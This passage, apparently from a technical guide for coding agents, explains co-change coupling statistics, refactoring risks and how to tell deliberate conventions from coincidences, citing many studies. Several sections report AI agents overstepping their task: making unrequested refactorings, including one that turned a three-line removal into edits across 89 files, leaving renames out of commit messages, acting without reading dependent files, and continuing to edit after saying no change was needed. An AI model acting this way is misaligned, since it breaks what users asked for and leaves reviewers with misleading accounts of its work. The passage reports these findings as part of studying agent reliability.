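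Sometimes a careful search finds neither a reason for the code nor anything that depends on it. The agent then has to weigh the harm that removing the code might still do against the drawbacks of keeping it. If it removes the code, it should make the change easy to undo and tell the developer what it removed. If it keeps the code, it should record where it looked and what it failed to find, so that the next agent doesn't assume the code was kept for a known reason.

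## Co-change coupling: files that change together

When developers at the billing company add a setting to their program, they also have to add it to the template that a deployment tool reads. Neither file imports the other, but the Git history contains many commits that change both. An agent that checks this history can find that the template matters before working out what it does.

Measuring co-change coupling doesn't require parsing any code, as Oliva and Gerosa point out in *Change Coupling Between Software Artifacts*. The method therefore works in every programming language and can link a program to a configuration file, a web page or a build script.

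### Support, confidence and lift

Suppose the billing repository has 1,000 commits. The settings file changed in 40 of them, the deployment template in 50, and both in 30.

Support is the share of all commits that changed both files, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Some researchers use the count, 30, instead. Confidence is the share of one file's commits that also changed the other. Of the 40 commits that changed the settings file, 30 also changed the template, so the confidence from settings to template is 75%. The template changed in 50 commits, so the confidence from template to settings is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

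Lift compares the overlap with what chance would produce:

lift = p(both) / (p(settings) × p(template)) = 0.03 / (0.04 × 0.05) = 15

If the two files changed independently, they would have changed together in about two commits. They changed together in 30, which is 15 times as many, so their lift is 15. A lift of 1 means two files change together as often as expected by chance, and a lift below 1 means they do so less often.

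Confidence alone can mislead when one of the files changes in most commits. Suppose the repository also has a changelog, which developers edited in 800 of the 1,000 commits, including 30 of the 40 that changed the settings file. The confidence from settings to changelog is 75%, the same as for the template. But the changelog appears in 80% of all commits, so the lift is only 0.94.

In real projects, two kinds of file can often change together simply because one of them changes often. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,679 pull requests to Claude Code plugins, which can contain agent files that define specialised assistants and skill files that give instructions for particular kinds of task. Pull requests that changed agent files also changed skill files 56.6% of the time, but about 73% of all pull requests changed skill files.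 The lift, which is the ratio of these two rates, was 0.78, so agent and skill files changed together less often than expected if their changes were unrelated.

Agent and command files had a lower confidence, 32.7%, but a lift of 1.40. Hereiz and colleagues found that this is because the files refer to each other by name. Agent definitions name the command users should run, and commands name the agents to start, so anyone who renames one has to update every file that mentions it. But the figures pool 2,592 plugins and treat all skill files alike, so a lift of 0.78 doesn't rule out a close link between a particular agent and a particular skill.

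Lift exaggerates rare coincidences. Two files that each changed once in 1,000 commits, in the same commit, have a confidence of 100% and a lift of 1,000. In a small project that Oliva and Gerosa use as an example, at least half of the 10,874 rules linking one file to another were based on a single shared commit. They kept only the 304 rules with at least four shared commits and a confidence of 66% or more.

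Researchers use different thresholds for deciding that two files are coupled. Oliva and Gerosa mention one study that accepted any pair with at least two shared commits and a confidence above 50%. Another required the shared commits to make up 2% of the history, with a confidence of at least 80%. The settings file and the template would pass the first test and narrowly fail the second.

### From past commits to a warning

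*GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) credits Ball and colleagues (1997) and Gall and colleagues (1998) with the idea of studying software through its version history. Gall and colleagues used the name "logical coupling" for the link between modules that change together. In 2005, Zimmermann and colleagues described ROSE, a tool that used such links to recommend further changes to a developer. ROSE used the method shops use to find products that customers buy together, treating each commit as a shopping basket and the changed files as its contents.

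Suppose a developer edits the settings file. A tool of this kind finds the past commits that changed that file and counts how often each other file appears in them. For each of those other files, it forms a rule, such as "if the settings file changes, the template changes too", and calculates the rule's support and confidence. It discards the weak rules and ranks the rest. If the developer then tries to commit the settings file alone, the tool can warn that 30 of the 40 earlier changes to this file also changed the template.

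ROSE uses only past commits that contain every file in the current change. If the developer has edited the settings file and a file created that morning, no past commit contains both, so ROSE recommends nothing. A later tool, TARMAQ, uses the commits that share the most files with the current change, so it would still find the template. Another method adds indirect links. If the settings file has changed with the template, and the template with an installation guide, this method can suggest the guide to someone who edits the settings file.

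Kitabayashi and Kobayashi describe an omission in HBase, an open-source database. A commit raised the version of the Thrift library in the main build file, `pom.xml`, but didn't update a rule restricting that version in `hbase-thrift/pom.xml`, which a later commit corrected. The main build file changes alongside many kinds of file, so its history is a poor guide to which one was forgotten. The method that uses indirect links ranked the forgotten file seventh. Their own tool, GitCF, also compares the wording of commits. It found earlier commits about Thrift and about version upgrades, and ranked the file second. In a test on 543 real omissions, GitCF had a correct suggestion in its top ten 40.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the best of three tools that used co-change alone.

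A coding agent can make a rough count with Git alone. The command `git log --full-diff --name-only -- settings.py` lists every commit that changed `settings.py`, along with the other files in each. If most of these commits also changed the template, the agent should open it. To calculate the lift, the agent also needs the total number of commits and the number that changed the template.

### What imports don't show

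An agent that follows imports and ignores the commit history can miss many of the files that change together. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined 852 bug-fix commits from four Python projects, including Django and Flask, which contained 3,695 pairs of files that changed together. In 23.5% of the pairs, one file imported the other directly. Following chains of imports raised the share of connected pairs to 52.0%, and also matching tests to source files by name raised it to 52.7%. The other 47.3% remained unconnected under every static view the paper tested.

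Co-changed pairs were still 26 times as likely as random pairs to share a direct import. Chains of imports were less informative, because they also connected 16.3% of random pairs.

The 47.3% figure includes pairs with no hidden dependency, because a pair had to share only one commit to count and developers sometimes commit unrelated edits together. Large commits also weigh heavily, since a commit that changes 20 files adds 190 pairs and a commit that changes two adds one. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge further limitations. They looked only at Python files, so a deployment template would not appear. They took the imports from each project's latest version, although the commits were older and files may have moved since. They also chose commits by searching the messages for words such as "fix" and "bug", which may favour well-described changes.

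The *GitCF* paper cites a much higher figure from Oliva and Gerosa (2011). Their paper, *On the interplay between structural and logical dependencies in open-source software*, examined 150,000 commits from the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects and found that 91% of the co-change links joined files with no structural dependency between them. It measured structural dependency by calls from one class to another, according to *Understanding the Interplay between the Logical and Structural Coupling of Software Classes* (Ajienka and Capiluppi, 2017). The closest match in Sehgal and colleagues' data is therefore the share of pairs without a direct import, 76.5%.

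Researchers disagree about whether structural dependencies lead to co-change. Oliva and Gerosa found that most did not, whereas Ajienka and Capiluppi found, in 79 Java projects, that structurally linked classes usually did change together. Part of the difference may arise because Ajienka and Capiluppi counted two classes as co-changing after a single shared commit. Both studies found that many files change together without any structural link, which matters more to an agent than the disagreement.

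A reader who knows what to look for can see some of these links. Jiang, Zhong and Meng (2021), in *Investigating and Recommending Co-Changed Entities for JavaScript Programs*, inspected a sample of functions that changed together. In 80 to 90% of the pairs, both functions called the same function, used the same variable or contained similar statements. In one of their examples, a Node.js commit added a function that checks callbacks and changed seven file-handling functions to use it. The developers forgot an eighth, `fs.read`, even though it closely resembles `fs.write`, which they had changed. Counting co-changed files could not have caught the omission, because all eight functions are in the same file.

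Change history also reveals links that running the program doesn't. *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) compared the two approaches on 50 past commits to ten applications. Two investigators listed the functions that a developer should check after each commit. One method then looked for these functions in the change history, and another looked in a trace of the program recorded while its tests ran. Of the relevant functions that the methods ranked in their top 60, 22% appeared in both rankings and 41.7% appeared only in the ranking from the change history.

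The links found only through the history included shared file paths, web addresses, event names and error codes. Like the `_nightly` pattern, these links depend on matching text. However, an average of 49% of the history's first five suggestions were relevant, compared with 71% for the trace.

### How often developers and agents miss a file

Most tests of co-change tools use artificial omissions, in which researchers hide one file from a complete commit and check whether the tool suggests it. For *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes*, Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026) instead collected real omissions from 17 Apache projects. They started with bug reports that developers had linked to the change that caused the bug. They counted a file as overlooked if the fix edited it, the faulty change did not, and the file already existed at the time of the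 faulty change.

Of 2,428 such cases, 45.7% had at least one overlooked file. Of those, 49.5% had exactly one and 89.4% had five or fewer. The 45.7% applies only to changes that had already caused a bug, so it is weak evidence of how often changes in general are incomplete. It may be too high even for those changes, because a fix can edit a file that was fine before. But Ramadhanty and colleagues suspect that developers who link their bug reports are more experienced. If so, other developers may overlook files more often.

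Co-change rules could have identified 69.7% of the overlooked files, according to the paper's summary and results table, though one sentence in the text gives 63.9%. A file counts as identified however far down the list of suggestions it appears. A developer who read only the first 20 suggestions would have found an overlooked file in about 39% of the cases with one faulty commit and about 29% of those with several.

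Ranking the suggestions by confidence worked better than ranking them by lift or support. This is compatible with the plugin example because the tasks differ. A changelog that appears in 80% of commits is a good guess at what a developer has forgotten, whatever else they changed. But an agent checking whether the changelog and the settings file depend on each other also needs the lift.

Agents can find many related files by exploring the code, but they seldom find all of them. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave agents 105 issues from three Python projects and asked which files each fix would change. Each copy of a project contained a single commit, so the agents had no history to consult. Some still tried, and the experiment's safeguards blocked 69 Git commands, including searches of the log for words from the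 issue.

In 83 of the issues, the fix changed at least two files, not counting tests and changelogs. Codex, running GPT-6.1-Terra, found all of those files in about 29 of the 83 issues. A simple agent running a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in about 32, but it also suggested more files that the fix didn't change.

How well the agents found documentation files depended on how the documentation was connected to the code. In qutebrowser, a web browser, most documentation changes were to a reference page that a program generates from the settings file, and Codex found 91% of the documentation files. In Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the documentation was mostly guides that the issues didn't mention, and Codex found 23%.

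New files were even harder to predict. The fixes added 175 of them, including tests and changelog entries, and no agent predicted the exact path of more than 2%. Fattha and colleagues note that the names of these files follow project conventions, which the agents rarely matched. Past commits could have helped by showing where developers put changelog entries and how they name them. Counting co-changes by individual file would miss this pattern because each entry is a new file, but counting by folder would catch it.

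It is still uncertain how much co-change counts would improve an agent's results. Fattha and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without the history. Sehgal and colleagues designed a memory system that stores co-change links for agents, but their experiment tested only the notes that agents left in earlier sessions. They plan to test the links later.

### Gaps and false links in the history

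A commit can mix several purposes. If a developer fixes an invoice bug and updates a list of public holidays in the same commit, the co-change count links two unrelated files. Tavakoli and Alimadadi found that such commits were the most common source of bad suggestions from the history. Merging two branches can have the same effect on a larger scale.

Many tools ignore commits that change more than about 30 files. This removes most mass reformatting, but it can also remove useful evidence. When a team changes a naming convention properly, it may update every file that follows the convention and all the code that depends on it in one large commit. For an agent about to change the same convention, that commit could be the most informative in the repository.

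Splitting one task across several commits can also hide a link between files. Counting pull requests, as Hereiz and colleagues did, regroups those commits. In *Towards a Classification of Logical Dependencies Origins*, Oliva, Santana and colleagues instead grouped commits that the same person made within 200 seconds of each other, after developers said they often committed one task in several steps.

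Young projects have little history to count. Ajienka and Capiluppi cite earlier research in which 90% of open-source projects on GitHub had fewer than 50 commits. If a coding agent writes the first version of a program and saves it in one commit, every file has changed with every other file exactly once, so the counts can't distinguish related files from unrelated ones. A longer history helps. When Ramadhanty and colleagues gave their tool only a quarter of each project's commits, the share of overlooked files it could identify fell from 76% to 63% in the cases with one faulty commit. But old commits also contain links that no longer apply. Tavakoli and Alimadadi found functions that had once depended on each other but no longer did.

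When a developer or agent renames a file, later agents can have a harder time finding which files used to change with it. If the deployment template is renamed from `deploy.yml` to `production.yml`, a tool that counts commits by path will treat `production.yml` as a new file and attribute the 30 shared commits to a file that no longer exists. Git's `--follow` option can trace a single file through a rename, but a tool that counts pairs of files has to match the old and new names itself.

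The most serious gap concerns conventions that nobody has changed. Nobody has edited the server's `_nightly.py` pattern since it was set up, and it isn't in the repository anyway. An agent that counted every commit that changed `invoices_nightly.py` would therefore find no link to the server job, however long the history.

Even when the consumer is in the same repository, it may rarely change alongside the file it depends on. Most commits edit a file's contents, while tidying a convention changes the file's name or location. A consumer that depends only on a script's name could stay the same through 100 edits to the script. The few commits that added, moved or renamed similar files are better evidence. If every commit that added a new export format also edited a list in another file, an agent should check that list before renaming one of the formats.

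### A link without a reason

Two files may change together because one depends on the other, or because both depend on something else, such as a business rule they both implement. They may also share nothing but the developer's habits. Oliva and colleagues investigated the strongest links in one Java project by reading commit comments, comparing versions of the code and interviewing the developers. Even among these links, the explanations ranged from a change of software licence to the restructuring of classes with a similar role. If a team updates the licence text at the top of every file, those files change together, but an agent can rename any one of them without affecting the others.

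The counts don't reliably show the direction of a dependency either. In the billing repository, confidence is 75% from the settings file to the template and 60% the other way. This difference exists only because the template changes more often, and it would be the same whichever file depended on the other.

To find out what connects the two files, the agent has to read some of the 30 shared commits. If each one adds a setting to the first file and the same name to the second, the template depends on those names, and renaming a setting means changing both files. If the commits only update a copyright year, the agent can ignore the link. The commit messages may also explain why the files have to match.

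## Refactoring and the promise to preserve behaviour

A refactoring can preserve a program's behaviour for one consumer and change it for another. An agent that finds no hidden link in a project's history may overlook this and go ahead with a rename, because a refactoring isn't supposed to change what the program does.

### Preserved for whom?

Suppose a billing program keeps each invoice's due date in a field called `dueDate`. Every evening it sends the new invoices to an accounting firm, using a library that labels each value with the name of its field. An agent renames the field to `paymentDeadline` with a tool that updates every reference in the code. The program compiles, the tests pass and customers receive the same invoices as before. But the accounting firm's software still reads the deadline from `dueDate`, so it records the new invoices as having none.

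To state exactly what the rename preserved, call the program P before the change and P′ after it. A use, u, is any way in which a consumer runs the program, calls it or reads what it produces. The change preserves behaviour for a set of uses U if

result(P, u) = result(P′, u) for every u in U

The result includes everything the consumer relies on, such as values, files, error messages and sometimes speed. The rename preserved behaviour for the customers but not for the accounting firm.

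None of the agent's checks covered the firm. The renaming tool and the compiler read only the project's own code. A test suite compares results, but only for the uses somebody thought to test.

The agent can't solve this by including every conceivable use in U. Programs can read source code as text, as `gengoos.go` does in Go, so even a renamed variable or an extra blank line can change the result for somebody. Developers who call a change behaviour-preserving have a smaller set of consumers in mind and seldom write it down. A change that breaks a consumer outside that set still counts as a refactoring, because the word describes what the developer intended.

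*Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft study in which 76% of developers said that refactoring risks introducing bugs. It also describes a case from Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications. While adding a feature, a developer moved nine lines from a long method into a new one, but didn't pass the new method the arguments that users type when they start the program. Four months later, a user reported that a configuration file no longer loaded after an upgrade.

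### Tracing bugs back to refactorings

To measure how often refactoring causes bugs, researchers usually start from bug fixes and work backwards using SZZ, a method named after its inventors' initials. Suppose a customer reports that large orders don't get their discount. A developer corrects one line and mentions the report's number in the commit message. SZZ finds the fix by that number, uses Git to find the commit that last changed that line before the fix, and treats that commit as the source of the bug. A second tool then checks that commit for refactorings.

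The last commit to change a line may only have moved it. If the discount line was wrong from the start, and someone later moved it unchanged into a new function, SZZ can misidentify the move as the commit that introduced the bug.

In 2012, Bavota and colleagues applied SZZ to three Java systems. They found 12,922 refactorings by comparing successive releases, according to *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti, 2020). They counted a refactoring as the cause of a bug if SZZ traced the bug to a commit that changed the same file between the same two releases. The refactoring and the commit could therefore be weeks apart and change different parts of the file. On this evidence, refactorings that moved methods between a general class and its more specialised versions were the riskiest.

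Di Penta and colleagues repeated the study on the same three systems and 100 more Java projects, using a tool that finds refactorings in individual commits. For Ant, one of the original three, they found 2,168 commits with a refactoring. SZZ blamed 187 of these for a bug in a file that the refactoring had changed. It also blamed 288 of the 12,111 other commits. Dividing the blamed commits by the rest gives the odds for each group, and dividing one group's odds by the other's gives the odds ratio:

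odds ratio = (187 / 1,981) / (288 / 11,823) = 3.87

The odds of a later bug fix were almost four times as high for commits with a refactoring as for commits without one. But when the refactoring and the fix had to affect the same line, only 83 refactoring commits counted and the odds ratio fell to 1.63. In the 100 additional projects, the median odds ratio fell from 2.13 to 1.13 under the stricter rule.

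Refactoring commits also tend to be larger than others, and larger commits cause more bugs. Even after allowing for the number of lines added, the odds of a bug were 2.29 times as high when a commit contained a refactoring, which supported the 2012 findings.

Di Penta and colleagues then read a sample of 384 bug fixes in which the lines matched. They judged that the refactoring had triggered the fix in 147 cases, or 38%. In 74 of the others, the bug was in different lines of the blamed commit. In 68, the bug was older than the refactoring. The remaining 95 involved such a mixture of changes that the readers couldn't identify the cause, though they thought it was unlikely to be the refactoring. Two people read each case, and they initially disagreed about 117 of the 384, so the cause can be hard to establish even with careful reading.

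Some of the cases in the 38% are only weakly linked to refactoring. In 29% of the confirmed cases, the readers found no specific bug in the refactored code, but the fix had deleted, reworked or reversed the refactoring. Without those cases, the share falls to about 27%.

One of the reversals protected a dependency that the refactoring had overlooked. Developers of Hive, a system for storing and querying large datasets, had switched a variable to a newer version of its type. The bug fix restored the old version, with a comment explaining that backwards compatibility required the old hash code, a number the program computes from a value. The newer type was a reasonable replacement unless something still relied on the old hash codes.

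This study is good evidence that renames seldom damage the code they edit, but weak evidence about their effect on anything elsewhere that uses the names. The odds ratio was 0.54 for renaming a method and 0.46 for renaming a class, and Di Penta and colleagues call renames "largely harmless". But their version of SZZ ignores every file that isn't Java. Suppose a developer renames the class `InvoiceJob`, and the server's configuration file still lists the old name as the class to start. The obvious fix is to edit the configuration file, and the rename would then count as harmless. It would also count as harmless if the fix were in another Java file, because the ratios link a rename to a fix only when both change the same lines.

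Ferreira and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on refactoring in general. They studied 27,450 refactorings in 12 Java projects, looking only at code with signs of poor design, such as overlong methods. They conclude that refactored code was less prone to bugs than unrefactored code. Part of their evidence is that 74% of the buggy code they examined had not been refactored, counting only refactorings that were the only one in their commit. That share alone proves little, because most of a project's code may never be refactored. They also report odds ratios below 1, which are more relevant.

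About 5.8% of single refactorings affected code that later became buggy, compared with 1.8% of refactorings that belonged to a group of related ones. The rate for single refactorings ranged from under 1% in one project to about 15% in another. The paper's abstract says that current checks for behaviour preservation can't reveal many of the bugs that refactoring causes, but the paper reports no experiment that ran such checks on those bugs.

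The links between bugs and refactorings are uncertain here too. In half of the bug reports that followed a single refactoring, the code had changed at least 19 more times before the report, and any of those changes might have caused the bug. Some of the reports weren't about bugs. Pairs of researchers checked 1,477 of the 6,051 reports and rejected 65% of those they checked.

Broken tests give quicker evidence than bug reports. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports Kashiwa and colleagues' finding that renaming a class, or one of the values it stores, is very likely to break existing tests. This is consistent with the low bug rates for renames, because a test that uses the old name can fail immediately and the developer can fix the problem before any user notices. A failure doesn't establish that the rename harmed anyone, since the test may only be out of date.

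### Refactoring that nobody requested

The billing agent had instructions to rename things, but agents also refactor while doing other work. *Agentic Refactoring* found 51,412 refactorings in agents' commits to Java projects. Of these, 36.6% were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring.

The true share of unannounced refactorings is probably higher, because the study identified refactoring messages by 87 patterns, including "Add", "Fix" and "Change" as well as "Refactor" and "Rename". If an agent renames six methods in a commit called "Fix rounding error", the study counts those renames as announced. However, commit messages don't record what the user asked for, so users may have requested some of the unannounced refactorings. Codex also made 89% of the commits, so the figure mostly describes one agent.

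Renames left out of the commit message make failures harder to trace. Someone investigating why invoices stopped in March might search that month's commit messages for "rename" or "invoice" and miss the rename in a commit titled "Fix rounding error".

Tian and colleagues looked more directly for refactoring that nobody had requested. They took 128 Java bug reports and feature requests and confirmed that none was mainly about refactoring. They examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote for these tasks, along with the developers' solutions. At least one refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers' patches.

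Agents refactored less often than people, but this doesn't mean they were more careful. A developer who knows the project may have good reasons to restructure code while fixing it, and may know which names other systems rely on. In 393 patches, the agent refactored something although the developer's solution contained no refactoring. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current agents may behave differently. The software around the model mattered too. With the same 12 models, 14.68% of patches from one agent program, OpenHands, contained a refactoring, compared with 25.85% from another, SWE-agent.

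Patches with refactorings had 58% lower odds of compiling than patches without them, after Tian and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, model, patch size and other differences. They found no significant link between refactoring and whether the patch solved the task. Refactoring may not have caused the compilation failures, since an agent that misunderstands a task may both restructure more code and make more mistakes.

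In one case the refactoring clearly caused the failure. The task was to add a feature to Jackson, a Java library that converts data to and from text. Successful patches kept the original two-input `deserialize` method and added a three-input version. One agent instead added the third input to the original method, and the code no longer compiled because a more general class required the two-input version. The agent had treated the method's list of inputs as a detail it could change, but other code depended on that list.

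To try to undo the damage, Tian and colleagues also gave patches that hadn't solved their tasks to a second model, which judged whether each refactoring was necessary and safe, then removed or repaired the ones that weren't. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second model, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19% to 47%. The second model may also have corrected unrelated errors, so the refactorings may not account for the whole increase.

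Some unrequested changes are far larger than these averages. In one project, a developer wanted an agent to remove three lines of unused code, and the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. A reviewer can't realistically check whether anything outside the project relies on each name in a change that size. Other unrequested edits have a more specific cause, such as an agent trying to make the code match an outdated instruction file.

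### When the user keeps asking

A vague request to clean up code has no obvious end. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would stop when little remained to improve. The study used 60 small Java programs already in good condition: 50 standard algorithms and 10 highly graded student assignments. A simulated user asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor each program ten times, without giving a reason or saying what to change. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds.

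Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round. On the algorithms, before they first stopped, agents changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program had, depending on the model. They also added many more methods and classes than they removed, which fits the complaint that agents' code grows large and tangled.

Agents sometimes resumed editing after they had stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, after about three rounds on average, but it changed more code after its first stop than any other model. On the coursework, it edited the code in 71.7% of the rounds in which its reply appeared to say no change was needed. Jiang and colleagues identified these replies by keywords, so some may have been misclassified.

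The test was deliberately difficult, and an agent that edits code when its user asks for edits isn't clearly at fault. The experiment also measured how much code changed, not whether the programs still worked. But it suggests that an agent's willingness to keep refactoring is poor evidence that the code needs it. Each extra round also gives the agent another chance to remove a functional convention. If a user asks three times for tidier names in the billing folder, the agent may leave `invoices_nightly.py` alone in the first round but remove `_nightly` in the third.

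### Broken callers and unread files

The clearest way for a refactoring to break other code is to remove a method that code calls. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model knows about the callers. They asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to refactor each of 150 files from 15 Java projects. For each file, they gave the model a list of the other files that called it and the methods those files used, and instructed the model to preserve those methods.

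Of 1,455 complete rewrites, 106 (7.3%) lacked a method that another file still called. The researchers' tool could detect callers for only 103 of the 150 files, so the rate among files where a caller could break was roughly one in ten. Dividing the work into planning, writing and checking stages made no significant difference.

Each model could return only the file it was rewriting. A coding agent in normal use could have updated the callers as well, so 7.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents leave a project broken. But the result suggests that asking a model to preserve a dependency it has been told about doesn't always work. Even an agent that knows about the server's `_nightly.py` pattern should therefore check the name after a rename.

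The paper also classifies 93.8% of the rewrites as high risk. The screening rule behind this label covers many kinds of change, including five or more changes to a file's imports or dependencies, so the percentage isn't a defect rate. Of the 65 rewrites for which the researchers could run relevant tests and get a clear result, 60 passed, including 50 from the high-risk group. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the rewrites were safe.

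Among 864 rewrites with detailed records, 78 changed an annotation, a label in the code that a framework may read. These changes deserve attention because they can alter what the program does even when the method and its callers remain in place. For example, if a rewrite drops a Spring method's `@Query` annotation, the program may return different records.

An agent without a list of callers has to find them itself, and agents often act before looking. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine jobs such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. A language model checked the log of each run against a list of the files the agent needed to read. Agents failed this check in up to 33% of the code-writing runs, up to 67.5% of the runs that moved or deleted files, and up to 98.5% of the runs that executed or tested a function.

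These are the worst combinations of agent and model, and the models were again older ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed in 23%, 18.5% and 73.5% of the three kinds of run. The check also penalised agents for reading files that weren't on the list, so a cautious agent that read more widely could fail. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of carelessness. The researchers' reading of the logs is more informative. They found agents that moved a function without looking at the files that referred to it, and agents that deleted the wrong file because they hadn't checked the imports.

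Written advice to read the relevant files first helped one agent noticeably and another only a little. The first agent, smolagents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, had its failure rate fall from 52% to 39%. The rate fell to 21% when Do and colleagues also supplied special tools, including one for tracing references, and selected the right tools and advice for each task. Some failures remained because the agent didn't look beyond the direct imports the tools had identified.

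### Breakage that leaves no record

None of these studies would have counted the harm from renaming `invoices_nightly.py`. Most of them detect refactorings with a tool that reads only Java. It recognises standard operations, such as renaming a class or moving a method, but not a renamed script or reordered entries in a configuration file. An administrator who noticed the missing invoices might also have fixed the problem by editing the pattern on the server, which would leave no numbered bug report or corrected line of code for SZZ to trace.

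The studies of agents have similar gaps. Waseem and colleagues searched for callers by matching patterns in Java code, which they acknowledge can miss reflection and dependency injection, in which a framework creates a program's parts and connects them. Tian and colleagues measured whether patches compiled and passed tests. Neither method would detect the accounting firm's missing due dates.

The rates for renames also average over names of very different importance. Most renamed variables are probably private to one function, where a text search can find every use. If one rename in a thousand affected a field like `dueDate`, it would hardly change the average, however much damage it did. An agent about to rename such a field therefore learns little from the low overall rate.

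None of these studies measured how often agents break conventions that software outside the repository relies on. A more direct experiment would give agents projects that other working software depends on, such as a scheduled job, a dashboard and a partner's system. Researchers would ask the agents for routine tidying, then run that software to see what had stopped working.

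## Telling a deliberate rule from a coincidence

The billing agent saw that 11 of the 12 script names started with a verb and took this for a rule. An agent can easily check how uniformly a project follows a convention, because it doesn't need to find a consumer. But a pattern can be common for no particular reason, and an exception can matter more than the pattern.

### Common, expected or functional

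A Java program that reads an entry from a lookup table usually calls both `getKey()` and `getValue()` because it usually needs both. Calling both isn't required, though, since a program that needs only the value can skip `getKey()`. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (2017) reports that bug-finding tools that learn from common patterns have flagged the missing call as an error.

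A norm can apply even where nothing depends on it. Django's guidelines tell contributors to test for true or false values with `assertIs`. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used `assertTrue` instead, in a patch that passed every test. The rule is useful because `assertTrue` also accepts values such as 1 that Python treats as true. But the agent was checking the output of Python's `all` function, which only returns true or false, so the two tests were equivalent here, though a reviewer could still object to the patch.

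Other projects are a poor guide to a project's own rules. Dang and colleagues collected 823 mandatory rules from 12 projects and found that only 12 closely resembled a rule in another project. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. Agents working on 500 tasks broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, although they were told in the prompt where to find the rules and asked to look there before starting.

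The `_nightly` ending is functional even though only two scripts have it and no guide in the repository mentions it. An agent that identified rules by counting how often a pattern appears would have missed it.

### Counting exceptions

Programmers of the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems follow many unwritten rules. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) looked for bugs in both systems by inferring these rules from the code.

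A tool can sometimes detect a problem from just two lines of code. If a function reads data from a memory address and then checks whether the address is valid, the lines contradict each other. Either the check is pointless or the program can crash, and the tool can report the problem without knowing which is true.

Other patterns may be coincidences. Suppose a function in an accounting program calls `open_ledger` and later `close_ledger`. One such function doesn't show that the calls belong together. But if 999 of the 1,000 functions that open the ledger also close it, the remaining one probably contains a bug. To rank the cases in between, Engler and colleagues used a standard statistic:

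z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it by default, which they usually set at 0.9. The numerator measures how far the observed share, e/n, exceeds p₀. The denominator measures how much the observed share would typically vary by chance, and it shrinks as n grows.

A 95% share is much weaker evidence in a small sample than in a large one. If 19 of 20 functions close the ledger, z is 0.05 / 0.067, or about 0.75, but if 190 of 200 do, z is 0.05 / 0.021, or about 2.36. If each function had a 90% chance of closing the ledger, at least 19 of 20 would do so 39% of the time, and at least 190 of 200 less than 1% of the time. For the verb names in the billing folder, z is only 0.19.

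A high z doesn't give the probability that a rule is real. The value of z depends on the choice of p₀, and with p₀ at 0.5, a pattern followed in 19 of 20 cases has a z of about 4. There is also no natural cutoff. Engler and colleagues first treated every pattern above a chosen z as a rule, but a low cutoff produced too many false alarms and a high one missed the interesting bugs. They then ranked the possible bugs by z and read down the list until false alarms became too frequent. An agent deciding whether to rename one file has no such list, so it can use z for little more than judging whether a pattern deserves a closer look.

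Engler and colleagues inferred which functions can fail, looked for callers that didn't check for failure, and found 195 bugs with 37 false alarms. Later tools for Java did far worse. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, reviewers examined 230 of the top-ranked reports from four tools and confirmed only 17. About a third of the false alarms concerned correct code that was merely unusual, such as a call to `getValue()` without `getKey()`. The Java tools probably did worse because they treated any frequent combination of calls as a possible rule, whereas Engler and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of rule were worth checking, such as handling failures and releasing memory.

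Some of the checkers for Linux and OpenBSD relied on naming conventions. One security check recognised some safe sections of code by variable names such as `from_user`. Renaming such a variable wouldn't change how the operating system runs, but the checker could start reporting the safe code as a security hole.

The statistic also assumes that each case reflects a separate decision. In Linux, the same forgotten unlock appeared in five device drivers because programmers had copied the code. Copying can also preserve a pattern after its purpose has gone. In one commercial system, four callers checked whether a function called `GetFrame` had failed, although only an early version of it could fail. When the function changed, nobody removed the checks, and later programmers copied them as the correct way to call it.

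Some deliberate choices appear only once, so an agent can't recognize them by counting how often they occur. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) had a language model read a single function, infer what its programmer had assumed, and work out when the assumption would fail. One function returned the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password. The model inferred that this was meant to stop attackers from learning who has an account. An agent asked to make the error messages more helpful could easily undo that protection.

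The method correctly explained 39 of 50 recent security flaws in a test, but it produced about eight reports for each one. Liu and Böhme designed it to find flaws, so the test doesn't show how often the inferred assumptions match what programmers had in mind. A model can also generate a plausible reason for code that never had one.

### Narrowing a rule to fit its exceptions

RepoNorm, a tool by He and colleagues, uses exceptions to work out where a rule applies. It analyzes a repository before any task begins and gives coding agents a list of the project's norms. Each entry contains a rule, the files it covers, the condition that triggers it and any exception. It also records whether the project requires the practice, recommends it or only appears to follow it, but not what the rule is for.

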